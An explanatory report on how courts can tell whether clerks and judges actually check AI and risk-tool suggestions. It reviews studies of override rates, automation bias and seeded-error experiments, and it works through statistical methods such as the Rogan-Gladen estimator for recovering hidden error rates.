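Kentucky has used some form of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, but many judges ignored its recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The Intercept reported in 2020 that more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared by early 2016. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. The article also described 2019 research showing that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who studies risk assessment, told The Intercept that judges interpreted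 "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that the tool did influence Kentucky's judges. It used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice can cite that advice if the release goes badly. Judges can therefore ignore a tool in most cases and still rely on it in close ones, and a single override rate would average the two.

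Elections can also change how often judges depart from recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. A court that saw only the drop in overrides might have concluded that the software had improved.

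In American immigration detention, by contrast, officers mostly went along with a tool after it had changed a great deal. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. It then recommended detention much more often, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Their supervisors then became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release. These were officials rather than judges, but the study comes as close as any other here to testing whether people notice that a tool has changed.

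In sentencing, judges may have good reasons to depart from a prediction they believe. *Judging Risk* explains that Virginia added risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines so that courts could divert the lowest-risk drug and property offenders from prison. The recommendations are advisory. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the paper reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

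According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, offenders' age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures in Virginia, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the advice implied. A judge who spares a man prison because he has a job may be weighing something the law allows, but longer sentences for Black offenders look like the bias that the tool's supporters hoped to reduce. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, always following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether the overrides made things worse therefore depends partly on how much extra crime a state will accept in exchange for fewer prisoners.

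### Ceilings on overrides

Juvenile detention reformers in the United States recommend a ceiling on overrides. Staff score each young person on arrival, and the score indicates locked detention, a supervised alternative or release. If staff can detain whenever they disagree with the score, they regain the discretion it was meant to limit. A high override rate is also an easily measured warning sign that either the scoring is badly designed or staff don't accept it.

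A ceiling on overrides works best if the agency counts harsh and lenient ones separately. In the mid-Atlantic city, the overall override rate was 18%, so a 20% ceiling on all overrides would not have been exceeded, even though judges were rejecting more than half of the recommendations to detain. Harsh overrides should have the tighter limit because their mistakes, unlike those of lenient overrides, never show up in the data.

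The argument against a ceiling is that it treats every reviewer alike. The best six or so judges in that city improved on the algorithm, and a ceiling would have prevented some of their good decisions along with their colleagues' bad ones. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right when reviewers differ so much in skill. They suggest learning from the best judges and, where that fails, constraining the worst.

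A ceiling on overrides also doesn't help when the problem is too few of them. Prison staff in Catalonia, Spain, very rarely depart from RisCanvi, a tool that rates inmates' risk, so they would satisfy any ceiling. The low rate could mean that the tool is accurate, or that staff don't want to be blamed for releasing someone it classed as dangerous. Low correction rates in Brazil or India are ambiguous in the same way. A minimum number of overrides wouldn't show which explanation is right, because clerks could reach it by rewording drafts.

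### How far the tools change decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One study they review pooled 22 observational studies and found that using risk tools was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). These differences aren't small, but more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and the pooled analysis rated the evidence as weak. The Dane County trial, which had a much stronger design, found no effect on the accuracy of decisions.

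The review reports that judges in that trial who saw the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but the trial's own counts give 75.5%. The 70% is how often the decisions of judges who never saw the recommendation happened to match it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance on the tools, which they think should calm fears about automation bias. That is a fair reading for American judges with risk scores. The immigration officers are a counterexample, although the review doesn't include them because it covers pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions.

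The review is also of limited use to a Brazilian or Indian court because it leaves out tools that classify cases or generate documents, which are most of what those courts use. The risk scores it covers mostly come from old-fashioned statistics and predict only moderately well. Researchers measure this with the *area under the curve*, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who went on to offend above a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. It is not surprising that judges often disagree with predictors of that quality, and their disagreement is little evidence of how they would treat a fluent draft with citations.

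The age of the data matters too. The Dane County and mid-Atlantic cases all predate generative drafting in the courts.

The mid-Atlantic court resembles a high-backlog court only in its workload. It runs around the clock, and its judges usually decide from a written report before the defendant appears by video for a hearing of less than five minutes. They still overrode 18% of recommendations, so haste alone didn't make them defer. But unlike a finished draft, the recommendation saved them almost no work, because they had to make the same short decision either way.

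## Automation bias and why wrong suggestions pass review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Accepting a risk score saves a bail judge almost no work, but accepting a finished draft can save a clerk an hour. The temptation to let a wrong suggestion through is therefore probably stronger with the drafting tools that Brazilian and Indian courts use than with risk scores, which researchers have studied most.

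Automation bias takes two forms: acting on a wrong prompt and missing what the system did not flag. A clerk who passes the false sentence about the airline's hotel acts on a wrong prompt. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a medical example, in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient. The second form can occur when a court's tool flags late petitions and the clerk reads only those. She will miss any late petition the tool didn't flag, and her override rate won't reflect the miss, because the log contains no suggestion that she should have rejected.

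Studies also measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on simulated parole decisions, uses the rate at which people agree with the AI. This rate is easy to collect, but it includes agreement with good advice. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 90% of the time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment in which participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, uses a stricter measure than the agreement rate. It counts a case only if the participant's own estimate was on the right side of a cut-off, the AI's prediction was on the wrong side, and the participant's final answer moved to the wrong side too. The rate is the number of these cases divided by all AI-assisted estimates, so it also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the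 AI makes ten mistakes in 100 estimates and the participant gives way on three of them, the rate is 3% rather than 30%. An ordinary court log can supply the agreement rate but not this measure, because it doesn't show what the clerk would have decided alone.

### Why an error gets through

Checking takes time that busy courts don't have. The clearest figures come from the United States and involve no AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff handle as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never responded, so nobody on the other side points out mistakes. The average file has about 55 pages. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on it, or just over four seconds a page,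 and have to verify more than a dozen requirements. Law students trained for the study to apply the same rules took 14.1 minutes.

The researchers found that the court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. If an AI tool had prepared those requests, the court could have reported an override rate of zero.

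Anchoring affects even reviewers who have time. People who see a figure or an answer first tend to adjust too little from it. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases influenced their decisions. A judge can also override the software and still be anchored by it. If the software proposes 2,000 reais for the stranded passenger and the judge awards 2,500, the log records only that he departed from the tool, even if he would have awarded 5,000 without seeing the draft.

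A run of correct suggestions makes checking less rewarding. Suppose it takes five minutes to check one label. If the tool gets ten labels in 100 wrong, a clerk finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of checking. If it gets one in 100 wrong, she works for more than eight hours to find one. She may reasonably decide to spend her time on other work, and the tool's remaining errors then go through. The experimental evidence for this mechanism is thin. In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues found that participants' reported trust in the AI made no difference to the results, but too few people accepted the wrong advice to test the link properly.

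Hurried human drafts often contain typing errors or half-finished sentences that make a reader suspicious of the rest. Fluent text lacks these warning signs. AI systems write polished opinions, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, but a polished paragraph can still get a fact wrong, for example by describing a hotel offer that an airline never made.

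Some courts and prisons also make it more work to disagree with a tool than to agree with it. Officials using RisCanvi, the Catalan tool that rates inmates' risk, can validate a rating with one button or modify it with another, but a different person must approve any modification. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagreed with the tool 3.2% of the time. The second approval is a sensible control on arbitrary changes, but it gives a tired official a reason to validate the rating, just as the work of rewriting discourages a clerk from rejecting a draft.

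### What Pakistani judges delegate

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of generative AI with sitting judges in Pakistan, which has about 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the assistant JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without the assistant.

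The researchers classified the judges' requests to the assistant. In nearly 60%, the judge asked it to explain the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to work out the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order without giving it much input.

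Automation bias could do the most damage in this last group, where the judge may have no view of his own to compare with the answer. The trial doesn't show whether it did. The main paper describes no seeded errors (deliberately wrong suggestions that test whether reviewers notice), and Telkom University notes that the researchers do not report hallucination rates. Judges could check JudgeGPT's answers through footnotes linking to the judgments and laws behind them, but the paper doesn't report how often they opened the links.

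Districts with more trained JudgeGPT users closed more cases, about 1,848 extra a year at the median level of exposure. The judges did not report spending more hours on research or administration. They probably spent less time per case, perhaps because they drafted faster, checked less thoroughly, or both.

The language model's comparison of judgments can't settle this either, because the model rated clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. An opinion that describes the wrong facts clearly could score well unless the evaluator also had the case file.

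### Two experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Agudo and colleagues planted errors in the AI's ratings, though their participants were not judges. They modelled their experiments on the RisCanvi procedure, in which the system gives its rating first and an official then confirms or changes it. They tested whether people would do better if they judged the case before seeing the AI's rating.

The first experiment had 150 participants in Spain, recruited through an online platform. Each read about three crimes (a homicide, a threat and a trespass), with seven witness statements per case. In each case, the statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system, scripted by the researchers, rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

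One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own verdict with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. In both steps, people chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

For the second experiment, the researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 260 Spanish speakers, most from Mexico and Spain. Each participant judged nine cases, three of which came with a wrong rating, though never the first. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements so that every case had an obvious answer. They also let people give their own verdict on a scale from 0 (innocent) to 100 (guilty).

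| Result | AI rating first | Own verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, the case with a wrong rating** | | |
| Own verdict correct | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 49 of 74 (66.2%) |
| Correct after confirming or modifying the rating | 26 of 76 (34.2%) | 32 of 74 (43.2%) |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 15 of 76 (19.7%) | 10 of 74 (13.5%) |
| **Experiment 1, the two cases with a correct rating** | | |
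| Own verdict correct in both | 48 of 76 (63.2%) | 26 of 74 (35.1%) |
| **Experiment 2, the three cases with a wrong rating** | | |
| Average guilt score when witnesses pointed to innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| Average guilt score when witnesses pointed to guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| Correct in all three after confirming or modifying | 39 of 132 (29.5%) | 40 of 128 (31.3%) |
| Accepted the wrong rating at least once | 32 of 132 (24.2%) | 27 of 128 (21.1%) |

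People who had already seen the wrong rating gave worse verdicts, even though the rating was no longer on the screen. In the second experiment, it moved their scores nine or ten points towards the wrong answer, although the averages stayed on the correct side of the scale. Wrong ratings did harm in both experiments, but correct ratings helped only in the first. The second experiment had more cases and a finer scale.

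In the first experiment, only 25 of 150 people accepted the wrong rating. The other 125, or 83%, gave a different answer from the AI's. A court that logged this would count 125 overrides of a wrong suggestion and might conclude that its reviewers were doing well. But only 58 people got the case right. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. They noticed that something was wrong but moved only halfway to the right answer. An override rate counts both groups together, so most final decisions can be wrong even when reviewers override most of the wrong suggestions.

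The order of the steps affected people's final decisions less than their private verdicts. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right at first, but only 32 were right after seeing it. They were still right more often than the other group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and in the second experiment there was almost no difference.

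The participants were online volunteers, only 12 of the first 150 had worked or studied in justice, and they faced no consequences for getting a case wrong. The researchers defend using lay people by citing earlier work that found no difference between them and professionals. The AI was also wrong in a third of the cases, more often than a court would tolerate from a labelling tool, which may have made people more suspicious than a clerk would be. The finding about halfway corrections also depends on having a middle option, and while a judge setting damages has many, a clerk choosing between two labels has none.

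### Law students with real case files

Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the Los Angeles debt cases, which are much closer to a registry's daily work. The assistant checks seven legal requirements. For each one it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why, and shows quotations from the file. A program discards any quotation it can't find in the original documents, which should prevent the assistant from inventing evidence.

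Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. Each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. Of 18 cases in which the claimant asked for more than the original complaint allowed, they caught 17, while the unaided students caught 11.

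The assistant did not help with every kind of defect. Students who used it caught 12 of the 19 cases with defective evidence for the debtor's address, and those who did not caught 13. Each group caught three of the six cases in which the claimant had not proved that it owned the debt. These numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helped or hurt, but each group missed half the ownership defects despite having training, a checklist and more than twice the court's usual time.

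The students with the assistant also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, which is automation bias in the strict sense. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. So a tool can cause automation bias and still improve decisions overall, and a court that finds its clerks sometimes defer to a tool doesn't necessarily have to switch it off.

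Two features of the study limit how far these findings generalize. First, the students used the assistant for a few hours, and the researchers warn that reliance may change over weeks and months. They plan a year-long study with the court. Second, the website marked any requirement a student had not finished within ten minutes as satisfied. That may be realistic, since a hurried registry also tends to let unchecked items pass, but it means that some of the errors came from the time limit and not from the student's judgment.

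Worledge and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments with law students. In one with 206 students, AI highlighting of passages in a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the document itself, while a summary lets them skip it. MarIA, which drafts case reports at Brazil's Supreme Court, does something closer to summarising.

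### How few of the subjects were judges

Only the Pakistani trial and the American bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah put an AI or algorithmic suggestion before sitting judges, and none measured how many planted errors the judges caught. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. It compared the model's decisions with the judges' decisions, but did not test how judges review a model's work. The most important question for a backlogged court is what share of wrong drafts its judges would sign, and no experiment has answered it directly.

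*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge as having a default decision and a degree of responsiveness to the algorithm, and shows that the design of an experiment can change that responsiveness. Even in a trial with judges, the rate of deference over a short period might therefore differ from the rate in the same courthouse a year later.

### Distrust, and trust that depends on the answer

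Automation bias is far from universal, and experiments on forecasting crime often find the opposite. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction, and could then revise their own. Participants learned that the program was right 68% of the time, and they changed only a minority of their answers. Knowing the program's accuracy may have made them less willing to follow it, and so may having already committed to an answer.

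Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of US federal judges. PYMNTS reports that 20% of them had formally banned AI in their chambers and another 18% discouraged its use. Judges who distrust AI this much are unlikely to defer to its drafts. But the override log records the behaviour of the judges and clerks who choose to use a tool, and they probably trust it more.

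People can also follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already believe and reject it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study decisions in public administration, call this *selective adherence* and distinguish it from automation bias. In an American experiment that Agudo and colleagues summarise, participants agreed more with an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* also reports an apparent bias against Black offenders in Virginia, which may be another example.

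Selective adherence is harder to detect in a log than plain deference. A court's overall override rate of 10% might look healthy even if its judges accept nearly every harsh suggestion about poor defendants and scrutinise those about companies. To detect this, the court would have to calculate override rates separately by type of party and by whether the suggestion favours or harms that party.

### Signs of deference in a log

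Review time is the most obvious sign of a careless review, but it is useful only when the time is extremely short. In the Los Angeles study, the unaided students took about 49 seconds per requirement and the aided ones about 37, and the faster group was more accurate. A court should therefore worry less about quick reviews than about impossibly quick ones, such as a clerk approving the transcript of a 40-minute hearing in 90 seconds. Long times prove little, since people leave files open. It would be better to log whether the clerk at least played the recording or opened the page that a quotation came from.

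A second sign is an override rate that stays the same when the tool changes. Courts and vendors replace models regularly, and a new version will almost certainly make a different number of errors. If clerks corrected 2% of labels both before and after an update, the two versions may be equally good, or the clerks may correct about the same share out of habit, whatever the software produces. The best-documented example is the American immigration officers who barely changed their behaviour after their tool stopped recommending release. To use this test, a court has to record the date of each update and check that the mix of cases was similar before and after.

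If the court distributes files at random, each clerk should receive about the same share of wrong suggestions, so large gaps between their correction rates are informative. If one clerk corrects 6% of labels and another 0.5%, the second is probably missing errors or the first is changing correct labels. Small samples can also produce gaps by chance. If 2% of labels need correcting, a careful clerk who reviews 50 will find no errors more than a third of the time. With 200 labels, that happens about 1 time in 57. Similar rates don't prove that clerks are reviewing well, as the mid-Atlantic bail judges demonstrated.

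The halfway answers in the Spanish experiment suggest another pattern to look for. If judges change an AI's proposed damages but the new figures cluster just above or below it, the proposal may still be determining the award. To check, the court can compare those awards with the ones its judges made in similar cases before they had the tool.

### The objection that the cases were easy

A low override rate is often the result of easy cases. Most claims over cancelled flights raise the same few questions, the software labels them correctly, and a clerk who changes nothing has done her job. If a tool gets one label in 100 wrong, even perfect reviewers should correct only about 1% of labels, so a low rate does not prove negligence.

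But the objection assumes that the cases are easy, which is what the court needs to find out. Debt claims in Los Angeles look especially easy because defendants respond to only 6% of them and the court granted every request in the sample. When the researchers had three people independently review each file, they found serious defects in some that nobody had previously had time to find.

RisCanvi raises the same problem. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, but that doesn't show that its ratings are accurate. According to Agudo and colleagues, only 18% of the inmates it classed as high risk went on to reoffend, and the officials who use it probably don't know this figure. The other 82% of ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since a person with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be a much higher risk than most inmates. But an official who almost always agrees with the tool is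 relying on high-risk ratings that usually aren't followed by reoffending.

The Spanish experiments also suggest that wrong ratings can mislead people even in easy cases. In the second experiment, every case had an obvious answer, but fewer than a third of the people who saw three wrong ratings got all three cases right.

A court can use its own data to test whether low override rates reflect easy cases. If they do, the rate should rise in files that are hard for reasons the court can identify in advance, such as a noisy recording, a handwritten petition or a claim that combines two subjects. If clerks correct noisy transcripts as rarely as clear ones, easy cases are probably not the explanation. Inserting errors on purpose is a stronger test, because the court knows which suggestions are wrong.

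### Remedies that researchers have tested

Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion has the most experimental support, but the results are mixed. In an American experiment on predicting missed court dates and arrests, people were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In another, on choosing healthier food, people who judged first were less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, although neither they nor the comparison group avoided automation bias completely. Agudo and colleagues found that when people judged first, their initial verdicts were more accurate but their final ones hardly improved.

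They therefore suggest reversing the roles. The person should decide, the AI should give a second opinion that may catch human mistakes, and a human auditor or committee should resolve any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement. A backlogged court would also lose most of the time the AI saves, since somebody would have to decide every case from scratch.

Quotations from the file are an easier remedy. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong suggestions, while verifiable evidence made them rely less. Their assistant follows that principle, and its users did well. But the experiment only compared students who had the assistant with students who had nothing. It had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. Quotations also help less with omissions, because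 they direct the reader to what the tool found, not to pages it overlooked.

Training changes how judges use AI. In Pakistan, judges trained on JudgeGPT itself asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are the hardest to verify. They also used it more for tasks in which they had already decided the outcome. That is encouraging, because a judge who knows what a paragraph should say can see when the AI has written something else. Whether the training made judges better at catching wrong answers has not been measured. *Превентивная психологическая подготовка судей к внедрению систем искусственного интеллекта* (Gulyamov, 2026) proposes a three-stage course against automation bias for judges in Uzbekistan but does not test it. In the United States, more than 45% of the federal judges in the survey said that court administrators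 had given them no AI training.

A court with a large backlog could apply the decide-first rule to a small sample. On one file in 50, say, the software would hide its draft until the clerk had entered her own label, figure or outcome, and the court would save that first answer. This would add little work, and the court would learn what the clerk decides without seeing the suggestion, which its ordinary log doesn't show.

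## Calculating the error rate behind a low override rate

The override rate, $o$, is the share of a tool's suggestions that reviewers change, for example 3%. It counts both corrected mistakes and changes to suggestions that were fine, so it depends on three other quantities, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. The suggestion error rate, $q$, is the share of suggestions that are wrong. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch. The needless-override rate, $f$, is the share of correct suggestions that they change anyway.

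In any batch, a share $q$ of the suggestions is wrong and reviewers change a fraction $d$ of those, so useful corrections make up $qd$ of the batch. The remaining $1-q$ are correct, and reviewers change a fraction $f$ of them, which adds $(1-q)f$. The override rate is the sum:

$$o = qd + (1-q)f$$

A court that knows only $o$ can't calculate the error rate, because it has one equation and three unknowns. An override rate of 3% could come from a perfect tool whose reviewers needlessly change three suggestions in 100, or from a tool that is always wrong and reviewers who catch 3% of its mistakes. If reviewers never changed a correct suggestion, the error rate would have to be at least 3%, but with needless changes it can be lower.

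In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined New York's official record on legal AI. The record includes a playbook that tells legal aid organisations to track the percentage of outputs accepted on first review. He argues that people can rely on a tool sensibly only if they know how often reviewers accept its correct output ($1-f$) and how often they catch its incorrect output ($d$). He found existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely anyone is to notice.

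### Two courts that both report 3%

Two invented courts each receive 10,000 AI suggestions, and each reports an override rate of 3%.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion error rate ($q$) | 2% | 12% |
| Detection rate ($d$) | 90% | 20% |
| Needless-override rate ($f$) | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Wrong suggestions | 200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong suggestions that reviewers caught | 180 | 240 |
| Correct suggestions that reviewers changed | 118 | 62 |
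| All changes | 298 | 302 |
| Wrong suggestions left uncorrected | 20 | 960 |

Court B lets through 48 times as many errors as Court A. Counting only the useful corrections would make the comparison more misleading, because Court B's clerks caught 240 errors and Court A's caught 180. Court B's clerks caught more because the tool made six times as many errors there.

Whether the 118 needless changes in Court A matter depends on what the tool suggests. If the suggestions are drafts, most of the changes are probably stylistic. If they are labels, replacing a correct one usually means entering a wrong one, and the clerks would have introduced more errors than they let through. Review makes the tool's results worse whenever harmful changes to correct suggestions outnumber useful corrections. This may have happened in the Los Angeles debt-case experiment on one requirement, whether the claimant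 had requested more than the complaint allowed. Worledge and colleagues report that the AI assistant alone was right in 93% of reviews and the students using it in 91%. The difference is only a few reviews out of 204, so it could easily be chance.

### Solving for the error rate

Rearranging the equation gives $o = f + q(d-f)$, and therefore:

$$q = \frac{o-f}{d-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen estimator* and use it to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect. In a court, a wrong suggestion corresponds to the disease and the clerk's review to the test. The clerk's detection rate is the test's sensitivity, and the share of correct suggestions she leaves alone is its specificity. Rogan and Gladen (1978) warned in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common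 a disease is. A court makes the same mistake if it treats its override rate as an error rate.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with rapid HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women tested, 12 (5.3%) were positive. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity figure came from only 32 people without HIV.

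For Court B the calculation is $(0.03 - 0.007)/(0.20 - 0.007)$, or about 12%. For Court A it is $(0.03 - 0.012)/(0.90 - 0.012)$, or about 2%.

The method fails when $d$ equals $f$. A clerk who changes 3% of suggestions without reading them will change 3% however accurate the tool is, so her log contains no information about its accuracy. The estimate is also unstable when $d$ and $f$ are close, so it is least precise for courts with careless reviewers. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate's variance grows with one over the square of the gap between $d$ and $f$, so halving the gap doubles the width of the plausible range. The gap is 89 points in Court A and 19 in Court B, so the same uncertainty about the override rate produces a plausible range more than four times as wide in Court B.

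The formula can also give impossible answers. If a test found that clerks change 4% of correct suggestions, an override rate of 3% would imply a negative error rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this happens often in medical surveys. Edwards and colleagues treat it as a warning that the assumed values were wrong or the test did not reflect the main study. A court that gets a negative error rate should ask whether its clerks behaved differently during the test.

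### Planting errors to measure detection

The most direct way to measure $d$ is to plant errors and measure the share that reviewers catch. If Court B plants 200 errors and its clerks catch 40, the detection rate is 20% and the estimated error rate is about 12%.

Another 200 seeds would probably not produce exactly 40 catches. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%, and the formula turns those limits into error rates of about 17% and 9%. That range is wide, but even its low end is about three times the rate assumed by a court that had believed its tool was wrong 3% of the time.

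The range of 9% to 17% assumes that $f$ is known, but it rarely is. If Court B's clerks changed 1.2% of correct suggestions instead of 0.7%, the estimate would fall from 12% to below 10%. A court can avoid estimating $f$ by having someone read the roughly 300 changes and decide which were necessary. If 240 were necessary, clerks caught errors in 2.4% of all suggestions. Dividing 2.4% by the detection rate of 20% gives 12% again.

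Seeds that are easier to spot than real errors cause a larger problem. If Court B's 200 seeds were crude and clerks caught 80 of them, the court would estimate an error rate of 6%, half the true rate. Announcing the test has a similar effect, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a crime laboratory, warns that declared tests may overstate accuracy for this reason. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 American study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones.

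Omissions are also easy to leave out of the test. As Williams notes, nothing in a text shows what is missing from it. Suppose 1,000 drafts include 40 with a false statement and 40 that leave out an important argument, and clerks catch 24 of the first kind and two of the second. If the court plants only false statements, it will measure a detection rate of 60%, apply it to all 26 corrections and estimate about 43 faulty drafts instead of the actual 80. So a court needs a separate detection rate for each kind of error and each kind of suggestion, since catching a wrong label and catching a missing "not" take different skills.

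### Auditing the suggestions that reviewers accepted

A blind audit is most useful on a sample of the suggestions that reviewers accepted, because that is where the uncorrected errors are.

In Court B, about 10% of accepted suggestions are wrong, so an audit of 300 would find about 30 errors, which scales to about 970 across all 9,698 accepted suggestions. Adding the 240 errors that clerks caught gives an error rate of 12%, with a range of roughly 9% to 15%. The audit is slightly more precise than planting 200 errors, and it doesn't require putting false statements into live files. It also shows that clerks caught 240 of about 1,210 errors, a detection rate of 20%.

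Audits work less well when errors are rare. In Court A, about one accepted suggestion in 485 is wrong, so a random audit of 300 has a better than even chance of finding no errors. Even if 1% were wrong, an audit of that size would find none about one time in 20. Statisticians therefore treat zero errors in 300 as compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, they calculate this limit by dividing three by the sample size. For Court A, the limit would be 97 uncorrected errors, nearly five times the real number. To lower the limit to 0.1%, auditors would need to check about 3,000 accepted suggestions and find no errors.

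Seeding gives Court A a much better estimate. If its clerks caught 180 of 200 planted errors, the 180 real errors they caught imply that they missed about 20, with a range of roughly 11 to 30. A court that doesn't know whether its clerks catch most errors should start with the audit, which may find enough errors to settle the question. If the audit finds none, seeding can show whether the clerks catch as many errors as they seem to.

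Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor who disagrees with 3% of correct suggestions will wrongly report about nine errors in a sample of 300 from Court A, which probably contains one real error or none. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, warn that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, and that doing so biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. In a court, the senior person is usually a judge, and clerks may be reluctant to say that the judge is wrong.

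Worledge and colleagues dealt with this in Los Angeles by having three trained law students review each file and taking the majority answer. Before the vote, pairs of reviewers agreed on 88% to 100% of files, depending on the requirement. These figures overstate the reviewers' consistency, because most files were in order and two people who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where reviewers found defects. Reviewers agreed 97% of the time on whether the claimant had proved that it owned the debt, but kappa was only 0.65.

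A backlogged court could use a second AI model as the auditor and have people check a small sample of its verdicts. The same estimator applies. If the model flags 8% of accepted suggestions, and the human sample shows that it flags 70% of wrong ones and 5% of correct ones, the corrected error rate is $(0.08-0.05)/(0.70-0.05)$, or 4.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this correction for AI graders, with a confidence interval and a way to divide the human checks that makes the interval as short as possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the grader must flag wrong answers more often than correct ones. People have to check suggestions the model passed as well as those it flagged, or they can't tell how many errors it misses. This matters most if the auditing model and the drafting tool come from the same company,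 because the two may make the same mistakes.

### Two reviewers and the errors that both missed

Courts can also estimate the number of errors without knowing the right answers in advance. Two clerks check the same batch of transcripts separately. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists.

The second clerk found 12 of the first clerk's 40 errors, or 30%. If she finds 30% of all errors and found 30 in total, there must be about 100:

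$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

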